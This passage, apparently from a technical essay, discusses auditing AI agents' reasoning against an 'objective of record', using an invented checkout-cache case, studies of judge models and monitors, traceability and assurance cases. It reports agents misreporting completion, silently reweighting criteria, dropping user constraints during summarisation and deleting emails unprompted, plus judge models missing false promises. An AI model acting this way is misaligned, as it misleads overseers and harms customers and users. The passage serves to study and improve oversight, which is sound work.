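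An amendment can also invalidate work the agent has already done. If the hosting agent had rejected a provider for lacking phone support, entry 5 would require it to consider that provider again. It could keep the prices it had collected, because they don't depend on entry 3. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) recommends tracing these dependencies, cancelling only the affected decisions and recording what replaces them. Restarting the whole task would also remove the outdated decisions, but the agent would have to redo more work.

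Lapsed requirements should stay in the record so that a reviewer can see why the agent once rejected a provider. The agent itself may do better with a statement of only the current requirements, given how much the old conversation seemed to hurt performance in the StateForge experiment.

Someone still has to decide whether a remark such as "it would be nice to have this running soon" amends the objective. If a model decides, it could write a misreading into the record, and every later check would enforce the mistake. The software can reduce this risk by showing the user the new entry alongside the complete current objective and asking them to confirm both. It should do this before the agent acts on the change, and only for changes that affect the task.

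## What a check of reasoning fidelity has to examine

With an objective of record, a checker has a text to compare the agent's reasoning with, but it still has to know what to look for. An invented case helps to work this out. An online shop's checkout page takes 800 milliseconds (ms) to respond. A developer asks a coding agent to cut this to 300 ms while always showing current prices. The agent works as follows:

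1. It times each part of the page and finds that price lookups take 600 of the 800 ms.
2. It adopts the subgoal of making price lookups faster.
3. It finds a script that imports the supplier's price list every night, and assumes that prices change once a day.
4. It adds a cache, which stores each price after the first lookup so that later visits can reuse it. Keeping prices for five minutes brings the average response time to 260 ms, and keeping them for 24 hours brings it to 210 ms. It chooses 24 hours.
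5. The software compacts the history. The summary reads: "Goal: checkout under 300 ms. Prices change daily. Cache in place."
6. It reports that the checkout responds in 210 ms and that the task is complete.

The shop's tests use fixed prices, and they all pass. The diff is short and tidy, and a security scan finds nothing. But a separate promotions system changes some prices every hour, so a customer may see a price that expired almost a day ago.

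### Questions for the audit

The agent's version of the task could have departed from the developer's at several points, and each calls for a different question.

| Question | Record to examine | Who or what can answer | What the answer can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the subgoals and assumptions together achieve the objective? | Objective of record, plan, list of assumptions | A judge model or a person; a program if the plan is formal | Whether the assumptions are true |
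| Did the agent have support for each assumption when it adopted it? | Tool results up to that step | A program can confirm that a cited source exists; a judge model can assess what it supports | Whether the agent missed other evidence |
| Did the agent add, drop or reweight a criterion? | The options it compared and its choice | A judge model, or a program that reruns the choice with different facts | Preferences that affected neither the text nor the choice |
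| Did each constraint survive summaries and hand-offs? | Every summary and hand-off message | A program for exact wording; a judge model for paraphrases | Whether the agent obeyed the constraint |
| Did its actions match its stated reasons? | Reasoning, tool calls and results | A program for simple conditions; a judge model for the rest | Whether the stated reason was the real one |
| Did it return from each subgoal to the objective? | Plan, with each subgoal linked to the goal it serves | A program can find unfinished subgoals; a judge model can assess the next step | Whether the agent's review was thorough |
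| Does its claim of completion answer the whole request? | Final message, test results, objective of record | A program for measurable parts; a person where the request needs judgement | Faults that the evidence couldn't have revealed |

A judge model should answer each question separately, because it can detect a fault and still pass the run. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in the trajectories of agents that work with patients' health records. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge's explanation mentioned that a reported value contradicted the patient's record.

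### Gaps in the plan and its evidence

The checkout plan fails even if the agent's assumption is true. Suppose prices change once a day, at midnight. A price cached at 6 pm stays in the cache until 6 pm the next day, so it can be out of date for 18 hours. The conditions on goal refinement require the subgoal and the assumption to entail the objective, and here they don't. A judge model could find this gap from the plan alone, without any information about promotions. The agent could close the gap by clearing each cached price whenever the actual price changes.

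The evidence also doesn't fully support the assumption. The nightly import shows that prices can change every night, but not that nothing else changes them. An audit should judge how well supported the assumption was using only what the agent had seen by step 3, much as Yuan and colleagues score each step against the evidence available at that point. If the agent had searched for every program that can change a price and missed one on another company's server, its assumption would still have been false, but much better supported.

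We can't tell from the trajectory whether the assumption is true, for the same reason that we can't distinguish two agents' motives when their outputs are identical. The agent's trajectory could be exactly the same in a second shop with the same code and no promotions. Someone has to look at the price history or give the checker access to it.

Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes how a team at Salesforce decides who should answer such questions. The team separates lookups, which an agent can answer from the code, documents or version history, from judgements, which need a decision that no search can supply. How often prices change is a lookup, but whether a five-minute-old price counts as "current" is a judgement for the developer or the shop.

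The Salesforce team's first workflow sent nearly every open question to an engineer. After the team separated questions that could be looked up from those that needed judgement, one new feature required only one human decision: whether removing a link to a data field should clear the whole value or keep its fixed part. The answer contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the workflow corrected the success criteria and tests before any agent wrote the code. Separating the two kinds of question is a practical way to save people's time for those only they can answer, though Pandey describes only two pieces of work and doesn't compare them with ordinary development.

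### Changes to criteria and constraints

At step 4, the agent changed a criterion without saying so. The developer set a limit of 300 ms, and both versions of the cache met it. By choosing the faster one, the agent treated speed as something to maximise. It accepted much older prices to save 50 ms, which the developer hadn't asked for. A judge can see this by comparing the rejected option with the request.

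The summary at step 5 then dropped the constraint on prices. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example of the harm this can do. A user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and tells it not to act until instructed. The summary leaves out that instruction and describes the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails.

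The same summary turned an assumption into a fact by dropping any sign that the agent had guessed that "prices change daily". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related fault called authority collapse, in which an agent's memory system keeps a claim but drops the source's limits on how it may be used. This happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. A summary of the checkout run could similarly mark the claim about prices as "assumed from the nightly import; not confirmed".

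### Actions, reasons and claims of completion

The checkout agent's action roughly matched its stated reason, because an agent that believes prices change daily might well store them for a day. In other cases, a mismatch between the two can be the clearest sign of trouble. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examined 456 recorded runs of a phone company's customer service agent. In one run, the agent looked up a customer's data use twice, found that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB, and said there was plenty left. It then sold the customer another gigabyte for $2.

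The sale broke none of the 19 substantive rules that Huang checked, including one that required the agent to check the customer's usage before selling more data. A reader who knew only the rules and the agent's actions would have had little reason to object. A simple program still caught the sale, because it allowed one only if the agent had read that the customer's data allowance was used up.

A program can check some claims of completion in the same way. When the phone agent said it had fixed a fault, Huang's program looked for a successful diagnostic after the agent's last change. It found none for 123 of 181 claims.

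Judge models may overlook the final message even when they have the whole trajectory. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, added four false promises to a scripted customer service agent's replies, such as a claim that it had cancelled a subscription. A judge told to check each step caught one of the four every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. The judge might do better if it had to find evidence for each claim in the message separately, though Mohammadi didn't test this.

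The checkout agent's claim of 210 ms is true, so a search for false statements would miss the fault, which is an omission from the message. After making the lookups faster, the agent measured the response time but never returned to the requirement about prices.

### How the audit reveals the missing test

A better test would have caught this fault. It could set a price to $20, open the checkout, change the price to $15 and open the checkout again. With the agent's cache in place, the page would still show $20. The shop could run this test after every change, but it would have to repeat an audit for each run. A supporter of output checks could fairly argue that the shop needed this test more than an audit.

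But as with the C compiler that accepted invalid programs, somebody first has to notice that the test is missing. Pandey's team uses a Compliance Matrix, which links each success criterion to the code that implements it and the tests that support it. For the checkout, it might look like this:

| Success criterion | Code | Test evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Respond within 300 ms | Price cache | Average of 210 ms |
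| Always show current prices | None found | None found |

The empty cells show where to look, but a careless agent could fill the last one with an existing test that checks whether the page shows the right price, since that test passes. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether the test would fail if the agent had broken the requirement. A reviewer can find out through mutation testing, in which a developer deliberately adds a fault and sees whether any test fails. If the developer made the checkout show yesterday's prices, every test would still pass, because the test prices never change.

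### Traceability and assurance cases

The matrix is a simple form of requirements traceability, the practice of recording which parts of a system implement each requirement. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, explain that AI-written code usually lacks links to its requirements and that developers often put off updating such links when code changes.

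Recovering the links between requirements and code later is difficult, partly because the two often use different words. In one tourism system, six files let tourists give feedback on sites they have visited, but methods that first search for similar text find only two of them. When Banerjee and colleagues gave a model the entire codebase of each of three systems, it found an average of 80.9% of the true links, but only 17.8% of the links it proposed were correct. Having two models argue about the links and a third decide raised the share of proposed links that were correct to 24.5%, but lowered the share of true links found to 71.0%. A person would still have to reject about three wrong links for every correct one.

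It is probably easier to record the links while the agent works. In *TraceDev* (2026), a separate validator agent maintains a graph that connects requirements, designs and code. *ReqToCode* (2026) turns each requirement into an element of the code, so code without a valid reference to a requirement fails to build. But a valid reference doesn't prove that the code satisfies the requirement. Such a system might also link the checkout cache only to the 300 ms limit, because the cache was meant to meet that limit, so the audit has to consider which other requirements a change could break.

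An assurance case adds the argument that a link leaves out. It states a claim about a system and sets out the reasoning and evidence for it. Engineers use assurance cases in safety-critical fields such as autonomous driving. They also look for defeaters, which *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) defines as reasons that challenge a claim. The claim that the checkout always shows current prices has at least these defeaters:

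- A price may change while the old one is still in the cache.
- Something other than the nightly import may change prices.
- The tests never change a price during a run.

In eliminative argumentation, engineers gain confidence in a claim by removing its defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. The checkout agent could remove the first defeater by clearing a stored price whenever that price changes, and the second by making sure that every program that changes a price triggers this clearing. The new test would remove the third.

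Language models can suggest defeaters, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using models to review assurance cases. But *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* reports that an earlier comparison found models' work wasn't good enough to certify mission-critical systems without people. The checkout list shows one reason for caution, since a model could easily produce the first defeater from the plan, but the second depends on how this shop sets its prices.

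Since nobody can list every defeater, an audit also has to record what remains unknown. Huang's assurance ledger classifies each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. For example, the phone company's rule against restoring a line after its contract has ended was addressed but not established, because the agent broke it in 30 runs. In the checkout audit, the response-time requirement would be established for the tested conditions, and the price requirement would be unaddressed.

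A lack of warnings isn't enough to mark a requirement "established". Huang's methods together flagged 407 of the 456 phone company runs, but Huang doesn't treat the other 49 as proof of compliance, because they may contain faults that none of the methods checks for. Even if the agent never broke a rule in the 456 runs, the rule's true violation rate could be as high as about 2.6%, at 95% confidence, because the runs covered only 114 separate tasks.

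### When to check

Checking every step would take a lot of resources and produce many false alarms. If each check wrongly flags sound reasoning 2% of the time, independently of the others, ten checks will raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of sound runs (1 − 0.98¹⁰). It makes sense to focus on points where the agent's version of the task can change or a mistake would be hard to undo.

A change of plan is one such point. The checkout agent made its main mistakes when it assumed that prices change daily and chose the 24-hour cache. A check before it wrote the code would have been easy to act on.

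Another check should run after each compaction, especially the first, before the agent continues from the summary. A program can compare the summary with the stored constraints and restore any that are missing. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that extracting constraints in a separate step and keeping them outside the summary preserved most of them.

An irreversible action needs a check before it happens. The checkout agent needs one before it releases the cache to real customers, who might pay the wrong price. Huang tested a rule that blocks the phone agent from restoring lines whose contracts have ended, and the rule rejected all 30 of the agent's recorded violations. The benchmark had scored 22 of those runs as successes.

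A program that blocks actions can't make an agent do something it has forgotten, so a final check has to look for omissions. It should compare the agent's claim of completion with every requirement and constraint still in force.

All these checks should use the objective of record. A final check against the summary from step 5 would pass the checkout agent, because the summary's only requirement is a response under 300 ms.

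The order of the checks also matters when one fails. In the Salesforce workflow, a judge model can downgrade a passing result but can't overrule a failed check, which keeps an agent from using a persuasive explanation to make up for missing evidence. But a false alarm stands until somebody corrects the failed check, so the workflow needs a way to send disputed results to a person.

### Testing the checker

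A developer can test a checker by planting departures in sound runs. Suppose, in a sound version of the checkout run, the agent discovers the promotions system and clears stored prices whenever prices change. The developer could copy the run, remove that discovery and make the agent assume daily changes instead. The developer would also have to make the later steps follow from the new assumption, because otherwise the checker might detect only that the copy makes no sense. The checker would then assess the original and the copy separately, without being told which was which.

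The sound runs are essential to the test. Mohammadi gave one small judge model 300 faulty customer service runs, and it flagged 99% of them. But it also flagged all 100 sound runs, so its warnings carried no information. A more useful measure is the difference between the two rates:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their sound originals flagged

Like the monitorability score, this measure is 0 for a checker that flags everything and 1 for a perfect one. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses it on 637 pairs of agent runs. Some sound runs should also contain harmless edits, such as a different order of fields in a tool call, to make sure the checker isn't just detecting edits.

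Ghafouri used both kinds of control in the clinical study and planted 416 errors, such as skipped laboratory tests and doses ten times too high. Six judge models given only the task and the final answer flagged 56% of the sound runs and couldn't distinguish them from the faulty ones. With the full trajectory, including the agent's reasoning, the average Δ was 0.75.

Most of that improvement came from the agent's actions and the results they returned. Also showing the judge the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered Δ by 0.18 for errors in which the agent misreported a value. This is evidence against simply giving a judge more text, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning fidelity because the planted errors were clinical mistakes in short tasks and none was a change of objective.

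The study also supports using programs and judges together. A rule-based program caught every skipped laboratory test but none of the wrong medical codes, while the judges caught 95% of each on average. Of all the errors, the program caught 71%, a majority of the judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. But the only sound runs Ghafouri included were ones the program had already passed, so the results don't show how often the program would raise false alarms in ordinary use.

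Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. One judge caught 44 of the 50 runs that Mohammadi had altered so that the agent stopped too early. When a language model did the same kind of work, it stopped too early in 13 runs, according to a rule-based program, and the judge caught only six of them.

The test should therefore include ordinary runs that at least two people have labeled independently. Each person should see the trajectory and the objective of record, but not the checker's verdict or whether the run contains a planted fault. If they often disagree about whether a step departs from the objective, the request may be too vague for a checker to enforce.

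The checker's own verdicts can't replace these labels. When Yuan and colleagues removed the audit from their method, accuracy on one set of questions barely changed (43.7% with the audit, 43.8% without), but the share of reasoning traces with no detected faults fell from 81% to 43%. This suggests that the audit improved the reasoning without making the answers more accurate. But the same auditing procedure counted the faults, so the figures leave out any faults it can't recognise.

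### How many warnings are real

Warnings about whole runs are less reliable when departures are rare, as are a judge's objections to single steps. Suppose 5 of 100 runs depart from their objective, and a check detects 90% of departures and wrongly flags 10% of sound runs. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the 5 runs with departures and 9.5 of the 95 sound ones, so about a third of its 14 warnings will be correct.

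If p is the share of runs with a departure, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of warnings that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the share of warnings that are correct only from 32% to 34%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 2% would increase it to 70%. If only one run in 100 contained a departure, just 8% of the original check's warnings would be correct.

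The studies of planted faults show the same problem. Ghafouri calculated that 63% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty.

A small test can also make a checker seem more reliable than it is. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms on 100 sound runs, but its true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 3.6%. If it were that high and 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's warnings would be correct. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1% would take about 370 sound runs without a false alarm.

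A shop might accept 14 interruptions in 100 runs to prevent four or five faulty releases of its checkout. Often, the agent can first try to supply the missing evidence. The checkout agent could write the test that changes a price and run it against the cache. If the warning was false, the test would pass and the shop would lose a few minutes. If it was real, the developer could see the fault from the failing test without reading the agent's reasoning.
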